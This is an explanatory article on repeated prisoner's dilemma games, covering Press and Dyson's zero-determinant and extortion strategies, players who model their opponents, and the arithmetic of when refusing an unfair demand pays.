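# Players with a theory of mind in repeated games: anticipating an opponent's response, ultimatums and fair terms

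## Repeated games and players who model their opponents

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, and each can see what the other did in earlier rounds. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses repeated games to model two firms setting prices, rival states deciding how much to spend on arms, and animals trading favours. A move earns a player something now and may also change what the opponent does next. Some players consider only the immediate reward, while others also plan for the opponent's response.

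In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can hold the other to an unequal split as long as the other merely adapts to her. An opponent who expects her to react to him may refuse the split, and then the two are in effect bargaining.

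### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker then supplied the name and the story of two prisoners in separate cells, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess. In the abstract version, two players, X (she) and Y (he), each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the usual payoffs, with X's first.

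| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter: T = 5 for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists usually add that 2R must exceed T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other (averaging 2.5 each per round here) do worse than two who always cooperate.

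Suppose the players meet once. If Y cooperates, X gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore her best response, the choice that earns her the most given the other player's move, whatever Y does, so she doesn't need to predict his move. The same holds for him, so they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

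Repetition lets a player reward or punish what the other did earlier, but it does not always produce cooperation. If both players know that the game lasts exactly a hundred rounds, they will both defect in the last, since it is in effect a single game. Nothing they do in round ninety-nine can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. The backward argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, and stays certain after watching him cooperate fifty times. A small doubt about the other's rationality can make cooperation worthwhile.

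If the players never know which round is the last, the backward argument cannot start. Suppose Y plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying X's previous move. If X defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. She gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so defecting once gains her nothing on average when the chance of another round is at least two thirds. If she defects forever, she gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later round, which lowers her expected total whenever that chance is above one half. So when the game is likely enough to continue, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, and two players who use it cooperate throughout.

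Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and it came first. It won again in a second tournament, although all sixty-three entrants had seen the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped since then. In the closest replication, part of a set of anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005, it finished fourteenth of fifty.

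### Memory-one strategies and long-run scores

A complete strategy for a repeated game must specify a move for every possible history, and the number of histories grows very fast. Much of the theory therefore concerns memory-one strategies, in which a player looks only at the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe the whole strategy. For player X, these are her chances of cooperating after both players cooperated, after she alone cooperated, after she alone defected, and after both defected.

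In this notation, permanent defection is (0, 0, 0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). The strategy (1, 0, 0, 1) is called win-stay, lose-shift because its player repeats her last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund simulated populations of memory-one players, starting with players who chose at random and adding occasional mutants. About 90% of runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those populations.

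X's four probabilities and Y's four determine the chance that any given outcome follows another. For instance, after a round of mutual cooperation, the chance of another is X's first probability multiplied by Y's first. Provided the probabilities are not all zeros and ones, each outcome settles to a stable share of the rounds. X's long-run average score is the sum of X's four payoffs, each weighted by its outcome's share. In the literature, "score" usually means this average.

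Two tit-for-tat players who never err average 3 each. If both have the same small chance of making the wrong move, one mistake sets off alternating retaliation that continues until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a long game, all four outcomes occur equally often and each player averages 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

In an endlessly repeated game between two players, a longer memory gives no advantage over an opponent who remembers only the last round. Press and Dyson proved that for any long-memory strategy Y uses against a memory-one player X, there is a memory-one strategy that would have produced the same scores. X's next move depends only on the last round, so to X, Y's use of earlier rounds is equivalent to choosing moves at random with certain probabilities.

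The result does not hold for a player who must use a single strategy against several opponents. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, drew 152 random pairs of memory-one opponents and searched for the best memory-one strategy against each pair. They then searched for the best strategy of a type that also remembers the opponent's first two moves. The longer-memory strategy never did worse and often did better, presumably because the opening moves help a player tell which opponent she is facing.

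### Many equilibria, many ways to divide the gains

The repeated game has a great many equilibria, including mutual tit-for-tat and permanent defection. This follows from the folk theorem, which is roughly that if the players care enough about future rounds, any pair of average scores they could jointly produce is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, since a player can always defect.

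In one unequal pattern, Y always cooperates and X defects in every second round, so she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. Each will defect for ever if the other departs from the pattern. Y dislikes the arrangement, but breaking it would leave him averaging 1 in the long run. X could gain an extra 2 by defecting in one of her cooperative rounds, but she too would then average 1. Neither gains by changing alone, so for patient players this pattern is an equilibrium, just as mutual cooperation is. The reverse pattern, in which Y averages 4, is also an equilibrium.

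Some equilibria rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Subgame perfection is a stricter test that excludes them. It requires the strategies to remain best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories the players never expected to reach. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test. But the folk theorem also has a version for subgame-perfect equilibria, so a vast range of outcomes is still possible.

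The number of equilibria matters here because most of them are unequal. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) point out in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that a repeated dilemma always contains a conflict of interest, since each player is tempted to cooperate a little less than the other and keep a larger share of what cooperation produces. Equilibrium reasoning shows that a division can last once the players have reached it, but not which division they will reach. It also doesn't show Y a way out of the pattern that gives him 1.5, because any change he makes alone lowers his payoff, and he can only get 3 if X changes too.

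The ultimatum game reduces this problem to a single exchange. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In experiments, proposers typically offer around 40 per cent and responders often reject offers below 30 per cent, although the textbook prediction is that responders will accept any positive amount and proposers will therefore offer next to nothing.

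When a responder meets the proposer only once, refusing money looks like either spite or principle, because there are no later offers to improve. In a repeated game, the responder can also refuse money now to get better offers later. Whether the proposer interprets the refusal this way depends on what he believes about the responder.

### What counts as a theory of mind

Press and Dyson divide players by whether they hold this belief. Their "evolutionary player" changes his strategy by some procedure that raises his own score, without explicitly considering X's score or strategy. A player with a theory of mind believes X has a strategy of her own and "the ability to alter it in response to his actions."

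Sigmund and Nowak objected to the first of these labels in a reply to Press and Dyson (2012), *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*. They wrote that evolution happens to populations, while a single player of this sort adapts. "Naive learner" is a better name. It covers both a player who makes small changes and keeps those that raise his payoff, and one who copies whoever is doing well. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* observes of many evolutionary models that a player who relies on copying shows little understanding of the game, since otherwise he would compare his options directly.

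*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012) is a commentary on Press and Dyson's paper. In Glynatsi and Knight's summary, Stewart and Plotkin consider a player to have a theory of mind if she realizes that her behaviour can influence her opponents. This is nearly the same as Press and Dyson's definition. Press and Dyson describe a belief that the opponent can change, while Stewart and Plotkin describe a belief that one can change the opponent, but Press and Dyson's phrase "in response to his actions" already links the opponent's change to the player's behaviour.

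Player Y has a motive to refuse a poor deal from X only if he believes that he can influence her strategy. Suppose he thinks that she changes it every Monday whatever he does. He believes that she has a strategy and can alter it, but he still has no reason to turn down a poor deal, because refusing would not affect what she does on Monday. A belief in influence may also be false. Y counts as a player with a theory of mind because of what he believes about X, and he can believe that a machine is flexible when it is running a fixed program.

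Glynatsi and Knight use "theory of mind" differently, to mean knowing how an opponent behaves and adjusting one's own behaviour to suit. This requirement is much weaker than it sounds, because a player can know an opponent's current strategy perfectly without ever considering what would make her change it. If Y knows all four of X's probabilities exactly and computes his best response taking them as given, he will end up where a successful naive learner ends up, only sooner.

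Psychologists use "theory of mind" more broadly. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to understand behaviour through mental states such as desires and beliefs. The paper's simulated player infers what others value from what they do. If Bob is such a player and Alice declines to help him, he concludes that she is probably selfish. But if he has just declined to help her, he allows that she may only be reciprocating.

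Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' player has a richer picture of another mind than Press and Dyson require, but it does not consider how its current action will affect the opponent later. It chooses the action with the best results in the interaction at hand, giving the other player's payoff more weight the more strongly it believes that the other is of its own kind. Someone could pass Press and Dyson's test with no view about X's desires, just by expecting her to ask for less if he holds out. Press and Dyson say that the details of the theory do not matter. How much more a player gains by modelling what the opponent believes about him is a separate question.

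### The same demand, met by two kinds of player

Suppose X adopts one of the memory-one strategies that Press and Dyson discovered, which always makes her gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 three times Y's. If Y cooperates in every round, she averages about 3.73 and he averages about 1.91. If he defects in every round, both end up averaging 1.

A naive learner who starts by defecting finds that cooperating more raises his score. He keeps cooperating more until he scores 1.91, and he stays there because no other way of playing against X's strategy would earn him more. He considers only his own score, so he doesn't take into account that X has collected nearly twice as much.

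A player with a theory of mind also considers how his defection affects X. When he defects, he loses 0.91 points a round but X loses 2.73, so she may prefer an equal split of 3 points each to continued defection. Suppose a hundred rounds remain, and ignore the few that the players need to settle into each new pattern. If he accepts X's demand, he gets about 191 points. If he refuses and X gives way after thirty rounds, he gets 30 points during the refusal and 210 afterwards, for a total of 240. Refusing earns him more than accepting if she yields within the first fifty-four rounds. If she holds out for sixty, he finishes with only 180. If X has left a fixed strategy running and isn't there to change it, he finishes with 100, 91 fewer than the naive learner, who accepts.

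## How one player can dictate the relation between the two scores

X's threefold demand belongs to a family that Press and Dyson named zero-determinant strategies. A player who uses one forces a fixed linear relation between the two average scores, whatever the opponent does. Press found the family by accident. In an exchange that he and Dyson had with the writer William Poundstone, Press recalled that his program kept crashing as it searched for stable pairs of memory-one strategies. The points where it crashed all lay on a plane. He had assumed when writing the program that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, but on the plane it doesn't. He showed this to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

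### A rule that X's own moves obey

School algebra is enough to derive the strategies. Let p₁ to p₄ be X's four probabilities after both players cooperated, after she alone cooperated, after she alone defected, and after both defected. Let f₁ to f₄ be the shares of rounds that end in these four ways over a long game.

There are two ways to count how often X cooperates. She cooperates in two of the four outcomes, so her overall rate is f₁ + f₂. One can also look at what she does in the round after each outcome, which gives p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + p₄f₄. Both sums count the same moves, except that the second starts and stops one round later. Over a million rounds, that shift changes her expected rate by at most one part in a million. In the long run the two sums are therefore equal, and subtracting one from the other gives

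(p₁ − 1)f₁ + (p₂ − 1)f₂ + p₃f₃ + p₄f₄ = 0.

The four multipliers are the changes in X's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. If she has just cooperated, it drops from 1 to p₁ or p₂, and if she has just defected, it rises from 0 to p₃ or p₄. Since a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever, the changes average out to zero. In vector terms, the outcome shares are orthogonal to (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄). Y's moves affect the shares, but the shares always satisfy the equation.

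X chooses the multipliers, and she can make them match the payoffs. In the four outcomes she earns 3, 0, 5 and 1, while Y earns 3, 5, 0 and 1. Suppose she picks three constants α, β and γ, and sets each multiplier equal to α times her own payoff in that outcome, plus β times Y's payoff, plus γ. When she adds up the multipliers, each weighted by its share, her payoffs add up to her average score sX and Y's to his average score sY. The equation then becomes

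αsX + βsY + γ = 0.

This is the linear relation, and X has imposed it on her own. Her only constraint is that p₁ to p₄ must be probabilities, so the first two multipliers must lie between −1 and 0 and the last two between 0 and 1.

Press and Dyson's derivation is longer. They put the chances of moving from each outcome to every other in a four-by-four matrix. They then used Cramer's rule, a standard result of linear algebra, to write any combination of the two scores as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a number computed from a square array, and it is zero whenever two columns are equal. In the determinant in the numerator, X alone controls one column, Y alone controls another, and the last column holds the chosen combination of payoffs. If X makes her column equal to the last one, both this determinant and the combination of scores are zero. The strategies are called zero-determinant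 for this reason, but McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, argue that the linear relation is what matters and prefer to call them autocratic.

### What X can fix and what she cannot

Suppose X wants to fix Y's average score at 2. She subtracts 2 from each of his payoffs, which leaves 1, 3, −2 and −1, and multiplies by −1/4 to bring the numbers into the permitted range. Adding 1 to the first two gives the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Y then averages 2 however he plays. For example, if he always cooperates, two thirds of the rounds end in mutual cooperation, and if he always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds.

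This kind of strategy is called an equalizer. X can set Y's score anywhere from P to R, here 1 to 3, but not outside that range. Her own score still depends on how he plays. In this example, she averages 3.67 if he always cooperates and 0.75 if he always defects. He has no selfish reason to prefer either, since his score is the same in both cases.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund wrote about equalizers, strategies that fix an opponent's payoff at a chosen level, in *Equal pay for all prisoners* (1997). In 2012, Press and Dyson knew of no earlier work on zero-determinant strategies. Sigmund and Nowak replied that they had already known how to fix an opponent's payoff, but had missed the much larger set of strategies that tie the two scores together.

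X can also use equalizers to train an opponent. She might raise Y's score whenever his last thousand moves show a pattern she likes, and lower it when they don't. A naive learner who adjusts his play to raise his score would drift towards that pattern. Press and Dyson are less definite about this than about fixed strategies, because X has to watch Y for a while before she adjusts, and he may be adjusting too. They advise her to change her strategy only slowly.

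X cannot fix her own score in the same way. To fix it at k, she would have to make the multipliers proportional to 3 − k, −k, 5 − k and 1 − k. The first must not be positive, and the last two must not be negative. If the scaling factor is positive, k must be at least 3 because of the first multiplier and at most 1 because of the last. If the factor is negative, k must be at most 3 because of the first and at least 5 because of the third. Both cases are impossible, so the factor must be zero, which gives the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0). A player with that strategy repeats her first move forever, and her score depends entirely on Y.

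Extortion ties the two scores together instead of fixing either. X chooses an extortion factor χ and enforces

sX − P = χ(sY − P),

so that her gain over mutual defection is χ times his. For χ = 3 the table shows the steps.

| Last round | X's gain over 1 | Y's gain over 1 | X's gain minus 3 times Y's | Divided by 26 | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
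| X alone cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| X alone defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column holds the multipliers, and adding 1 to the first two gives X's strategy, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The multipliers average zero, so X's gain minus three times Y's also averages zero. Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same relation, but a larger one makes X's chance of cooperating change less from round to round.

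If Y always cooperates, both players cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds and X defects in the other 4, which gives the averages in the earlier example, 3.73 for her and 1.91 for him. If he chooses by a fair coin toss each round, she averages 2.56 and he averages 1.52. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating for good, because she never cooperates after mutual defection, and both average 1. In each case her gain above 1, the score for mutual defection, is three times his, though in the last case both gains are zero.

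With the usual payoffs, when Y cooperates fully, X averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Y averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). Raising χ from 3 to 5 increases X's average by 0.21 and reduces Y's by 0.32. As χ grows without limit, X's average approaches 4.33 and Y's falls towards 1, where Y would have no reason left to cooperate.

The other end of the scale is χ = 1. The gains then differ by 0, −5, 5 and 0, and dividing by 5 gives the multipliers 0, −1, 1 and 0. Adding 1 to the first two gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. So tit-for-tat is an extortionate strategy with a fair demand. It guarantees both players the same score, but that score can be anything from 1 to 3.

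### Why a naive learner gives in

Once X has fixed her strategy, Y can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much, and a naive learner in Y's position ignores her larger gain.

Suppose he starts by always defecting, so both players score 1 per round. If he cooperates once, he loses 1 point in that round. X cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and if he has gone back to defecting, she continues with probability 1/2 each time. She cooperates for 7/13 rounds on average, and he gains 4 points each time, or 2.15 in all. His average net gain is 1.15 points, so he has reason to cooperate a little more often after mutual defection.

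By the time he cooperates in every round, defecting no longer raises his total score. If he defects once when X cooperates, he gains 2 at once, but her chance of cooperating next falls from 11/13 to 1/2, and he loses about 2.45 over the following rounds as a result. If he defects once when X defects, he gains 1 at once and loses about 1.91 later.

These calculations cover only the beginning and end of Y's path, so Press and Dyson simulated the middle. They gave X a strategy with χ = 5 and let Y change his four probabilities in small steps, each of which raised his score. The direction of the steps depends on how easily he can change each probability, so they tried different weights for the four. In all ten runs they plotted, X reached her maximum score of 3.94 while Y reached 1.59. They report that many more runs ended the same way, but acknowledge that they had not proved every learner would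 reach this outcome.

They also noticed that a permanent defector gains by starting to cooperate only if T + S is greater than 2P. The usual payoffs meet this condition, since T + S is 5 and 2P is 2. If P were 2.6 instead of 1, they wouldn't, and a learner who took only small steps from permanent defection would keep defecting.

Later proofs rely on the same condition. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, report that Chen and Zinger proved the prediction for a subset of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Their own proof covers players who value later rounds less than earlier ones. X uses a zero-determinant strategy under which the two scores rise and fall together, and Y keeps changing his strategy to raise his score until no change would raise it further. If T + S exceeds 2P and the players care enough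 about the future, Y always ends up cooperating in every round, wherever he started. The opening move is the only one where cooperating more can at first lower his score, but it raises his score once his other probabilities of cooperating have risen.

Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, found that the result fails in some other prisoner's dilemmas. In those games, a selfish learner can reach a strategy where every small change lowers his score, although a very different strategy would score higher. So Press and Dyson's conjecture holds for the usual payoffs and for a wide class of similar games, but not for every prisoner's dilemma. The proofs also assume that Y can tell which changes raise his long-run score. A learner who has to estimate this from a few dozen rounds will sometimes make a change that lowers it.

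All this concerns one learner facing one fixed opponent. Sigmund and Nowak pointed out in their reply that in an evolving population, a successful strategy spreads, so the players who use it meet each other more often. If two players each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, both demands can be met only if neither gains anything.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, modelled such populations. In large populations, extortion was unstable because a mutant who accepted an extortioner's terms earned more than extortioners earned from each other. In small ones, it could last if the demand was high enough. In the extreme case of a population of two, all that matters is outscoring the one opponent. Extortion still helped the larger populations. Extortioners do as well as permanent defectors in a population of defectors, so they can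 spread there by chance, and cooperative strategies can then do well against them. When the researchers barred extortionate strategies from the simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

### Why a longer memory does not help Y

Y cannot escape the relation by playing a more complicated strategy. The argument about X's average change in cooperation holds for any sequence of moves by Y, even if he remembers the last thousand rounds, looks for regularities in X's play, or changes his strategy so often that the game never settles down. For example, if he keeps alternating between a thousand rounds of cooperation and a thousand of defection, X's gain will still average three times his.

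Press and Dyson's theorem about memory-one equivalents covers the elaborate plans. They proved separately that switching strategies rapidly doesn't help Y either. Even if he uses new probabilities in every round, the results match those of a single fixed strategy, found by averaging the probabilities he actually used after each outcome. The economist Drew Fudenberg told them that the memory theorem was less surprising than it looked. The rounds of a repeated game have no physical connection, so a player's only reason to consider the past is that his opponent does.

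The theorem does not cover how Y finds his best strategy. If he has kept a record of X's moves, he can estimate her four probabilities and work out the best reply, but if he remembers only the last round, he has to find it by trial and error. Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate a long-memory strategy for some time to calculate its memory-one equivalent, so this is not a shortcut.

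The more important omission is that X must keep using a memory-one strategy. Suppose she reviews the game every thousand rounds and lowers χ if Y has mostly defected. Between reviews she may use only the last round, but over the whole game her behaviour depends on thousands of earlier moves. The theorem then no longer applies, and Y can affect the terms by continuing to defect. Press and Dyson's claim that X has the advantage is therefore strongest when nobody can change her strategy during the game.

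### Short games, mistakes and other games

The long-run averages apply to a game that never ends. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, studied games in which another round follows with a fixed probability w. With the usual payoffs, equalizers exist only if w is at least 1/2, and extortionate strategies only if w is greater than 1/2. Above that threshold, X's extortion factor must also be large enough, and the table gives the smallest value their formula allows.

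| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Smallest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.00 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |

In a short game, X can enforce a harsh demand but not a mild one, because an extortioner must open with defection. Suppose w = 0.8 and Y always cooperates. Even if X cooperates in every round after the first, her gain is still 1.71 times his, and she can't bring the ratio any closer to equality. The minimum ratio she can enforce is slightly higher, at 1.83, because the same strategy must also work against opponents who defect. Ichinose and Masuda state that their results hold against opponents with longer memories. They also prove that the only other memory-one strategies that force a linear relation are those that cooperate with the same probability in every round, regardless of past moves.

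The short proof also covers a game of known length, almost unchanged. Over N rounds the changes in X's chance of cooperating add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/N. If she opens with defection and uses the χ = 3 strategy from the table of gains, her expected average gain is at least three times Y's and exceeds that by at most 26/N points. For a hundred rounds, that limit is 0.26 points. In a single game, chance can move the scores further from the line. A known end also gives Y the usual reason to defect in the last round.

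Mistakes by X do more damage. Extortion requires her never to cooperate after mutual defection, but if she makes a mistake in one round in a hundred, she sometimes will. She can adjust her other probabilities and still enforce a threefold relation, but no longer around a baseline of exactly 1. With the same divisor of 26, the baseline rises to 1.13. If Y always defects, he then averages 1.08 and she falls slightly behind at 0.98. Misreading Y's moves has a similar effect, because she will sometimes mistake mutual defection for a round in which he cooperated. Y's own mistakes don't affect the relation, since for X they are just part of how he plays.

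Many real exchanges offer more than two choices. McAvoy and Hauert analysed a game in which each player decides how much to give the other, up to some maximum. A gift takes less from the giver's score than it adds to the recipient's. They proved that X can enforce an extortionate relation by giving only nothing or the maximum, even though Y can choose any amount in between. If the maximum gift takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient's score, X can enforce a threefold demand whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.6. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) defines zero-determinant strategies for any number of players, each with any finite set of actions.

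X's power also depends on the kind of conflict. In the game of chicken, each player would like the other to back down, but mutual defection is the worst result for both. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, uses payoffs of 7 for defecting against a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for mutual defection. Y can guarantee himself 2 by always cooperating. Even if X defects in every round, she gets only 7 to his 2, so she cannot enforce an extortion factor above 3.5. Roemheld also found that a player who can guarantee himself more than the mutual-defection payoff, as Y can here, may be able to extort the extortioner.

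## Refusing an unfair demand, and standoffs between players who hold out

Press and Dyson conclude that the repeated dilemma becomes an ultimatum game once X can change her strategy and Y knows it.

### A strategy as an offer

X makes her offer through her moves, without announcing that she wants three times Y's gain. Once Y has seen enough of her replies, he can work out that full cooperation will bring him 1.91 points a round and her 3.73. He accepts by cooperating in every round and rejects by defecting in every round, which leaves them both with 1 point a round. If he rejects, X must decide whether to keep χ at 3 or lower it, perhaps to 1. Press and Dyson advise her to keep watching Y's play and to suspect a refusal if it doesn't move in the direction that benefits them both.

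In the laboratory version of the ultimatum game, a rejection is final, but here Y can turn the offer down for a while, see what X does, and still accept later. He can also refuse in part, by defecting only now and then. Either way, X loses three points for every point Y loses.

Y still wants to refuse no more than necessary. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues address this problem for repeated games in general. They compute behaviour that punishes the other player enough while leaving the punisher with the highest possible score.

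### When X has gone to lunch

Press and Dyson also imagine an X who has fixed her strategy and gone to lunch. Y's defections can no longer influence her, however good his theory of mind is, so his best reply is full cooperation, the same as a naive learner's. Dyson called going to lunch the winning strategy, according to the introduction to Press and Dyson's exchange with Poundstone.

Their advice to X is to leave if Y is a naive learner and to stay if he has a theory of mind. The advice to stay is debatable, because staying lets her lower χ when he refuses, which gives him a reason to refuse. If he could see that she had left, he would accept, because leaving commits her to her strategy and removes his motive for resisting it.

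The commitment works only if Y believes in it. If X leaves and he thinks she is still watching, he may defect for the whole game, leaving each of them with about 100 points after a hundred rounds. If she stays and he thinks she has left, he accepts, and she still gets her 3.73 a round. She therefore wants him to think she has left whether or not she has, so he has reason to doubt any sign of it. Leaving is also risky for her, because Y may be unable to change his strategy.

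### When refusal pays

Suppose X makes the χ = 3 demand over 100 rounds, and Y refuses for 10 rounds, then gives in if X hasn't switched to equal terms. If we again leave out the short transitions, he loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, or 9.1 in all. If she does switch, he gains 1.09 points in each of the other 90 rounds, or 98.2 in all. Refusing therefore raises his expected score if he puts the chance of her switching above 9.1/98.2, or about 9%.

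X can offer equal terms at once and collect 300 points, or hold out for the 10 rounds and offer equal terms only if he is still refusing at the end. While she holds out, she gets 2 points a round less than under equal terms, 20 in all. If he gives in, she gets 0.73 points a round more than under equal terms for the remaining 90 rounds, or 65.5 in all. Holding out is therefore better on average only if the chance that he gives in is above 20/65.5, about 31%.

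The same calculation for other demands gives these thresholds.

| Extortion factor | Y's score if he accepts | Y should refuse if X's chance of switching exceeds | X should hold out if Y's chance of giving in exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.54 | 37% | 72% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.91 | 9% | 31% |
| 5 | 1.59 | 5% | 24% |

Y has less to lose by refusing a harsher demand and more to win back, so even a small chance that X will back down makes refusal worthwhile. X also has more to win from a harsher demand, but the chance of success she needs to justify holding out falls more slowly.

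The length of the game matters as much as the demand. With 1,000 rounds to play and χ = 3, Y needs only a 1% chance of success to justify refusing for ten rounds, and X needs a 3% chance to justify holding out for ten. With 20 rounds to play, Y needs an 83% chance, and X should concede at once even if she is certain that Y would give in after ten rounds.

These figures depend on several assumptions. If X would lower χ only to 2, Y's threshold rises from 9% to 30%. The figures also assume that Y returns to cooperation promptly once the terms improve, and that X recognises a refusal, which at first looks much like the play of a naive learner who starts by defecting. The calculation leaves out any later opponents of X who are watching, and giving in to Y may encourage them to refuse as well.

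The thresholds also depend on guesses, and both players can have reason to hold out at once. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that the other will yield. After ten rounds of mutual defection, each has lost 20 points compared with equal terms, and neither can recover them by yielding now. With 90 rounds left, Y needs a 10% chance that X will yield to justify holding out for ten more rounds, and X needs a 34% chance that Y will, so both carry on unless their guesses have changed much. X loses her reason to hold out first. With 50 rounds left she needs a 69% chance, and with fewer than 38 left, she would lose more by holding out for another ten rounds than she could win.

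### Recognising extortion from the record of play

Y has to notice that X is extorting him before he can refuse. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how to tell from her moves. Y counts how often she cooperated after each of the four outcomes. If she is an extortioner, she never cooperates after mutual defection, and her chances of cooperating after the two mixed outcomes add up to less than 1. With the usual payoffs, her chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation is twice that sum plus 1, all divided by 3. For the χ = 3 strategy, the chances after the mixed outcomes are 1/2 and 7/26, which add up to about 0.77, so her chance after mutual cooperation is 11/13, or about 0.85.

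A short record of play won't match an extortioner's probabilities exactly. Knight and colleagues give a 20-round example in which an extortioner with χ = 2 plays an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Her probabilities of cooperating after the four possible outcomes of the previous round were 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, but she actually cooperated 2 times out of 2, 1 out of 5, 3 out of 8 and 0 out of 4. Their method finds the extortionate pattern closest to these counts and measures the remaining squared error. For this game it gives an extortion factor of 1.94 and an error of 0.04, whereas a player who always cooperates has an error of 1.24. A low error is not enough to identify an extortioner, because a player who always defects has an error of only 0.06. The factor rules that player out, because it is −2.9 and an extortioner's must be above 1.

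Knight and colleagues found that some strategies became recognisable after about ten rounds, while others needed many more. Y's own play limits what he can learn about X's strategy. If he always cooperates, he never sees how X responds to his defections, so a player who accepts X's terms without resisting has the least evidence of what those terms are.

Y also can't tell from the record whether X is watching. Until X changes her strategy, her play looks the same as that of a program left running unattended. Y can find out only by refusing and waiting, and each round without a change makes it more likely that X has left.

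Many good strategies seem to use a simpler kind of recognition. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies, in which extortioners with factors of 2, 3 and 4 outscored their opponents in about 86% of matches but finished 200th to 202nd on total score. The extortioners spent roughly two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. The best scorers, many of them trained by machine, cooperated with each other and extorted only weak opponents. These programs adjust to an opponent's early moves without needing to believe that she can change, so their success is evidence for flexible play more than for a theory of mind.

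### Refusing in a way that teaches

An X who learns by trial and error has no reason to lower χ against an opponent who always defects, because she averages 1 whether χ is 2 or 20. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies that would lower X's own score whenever she raised χ. They call such strategies unbending.

Y can use the same algebra as X to build a strategy that enforces a relation between their scores. He cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 1/8 after he alone cooperated, 1 after he alone defected, and 1/4 after mutual defection. His score then falls short of 3 points by exactly twice as much as hers, whatever she does. If X also enforces her own relation, the two equations together determine both scores.

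| X's extortion factor | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | close to 3 | close to 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

X still outscores Y at every factor χ above 1, so if she only wants to beat him, she has no reason to stop. If she wants points, she will lower χ until the terms are equal. While Y tries to teach her this, he averages 1.40 against χ = 3, when he could get 1.91 by cooperating fully. He recovers the difference only if she is learning.

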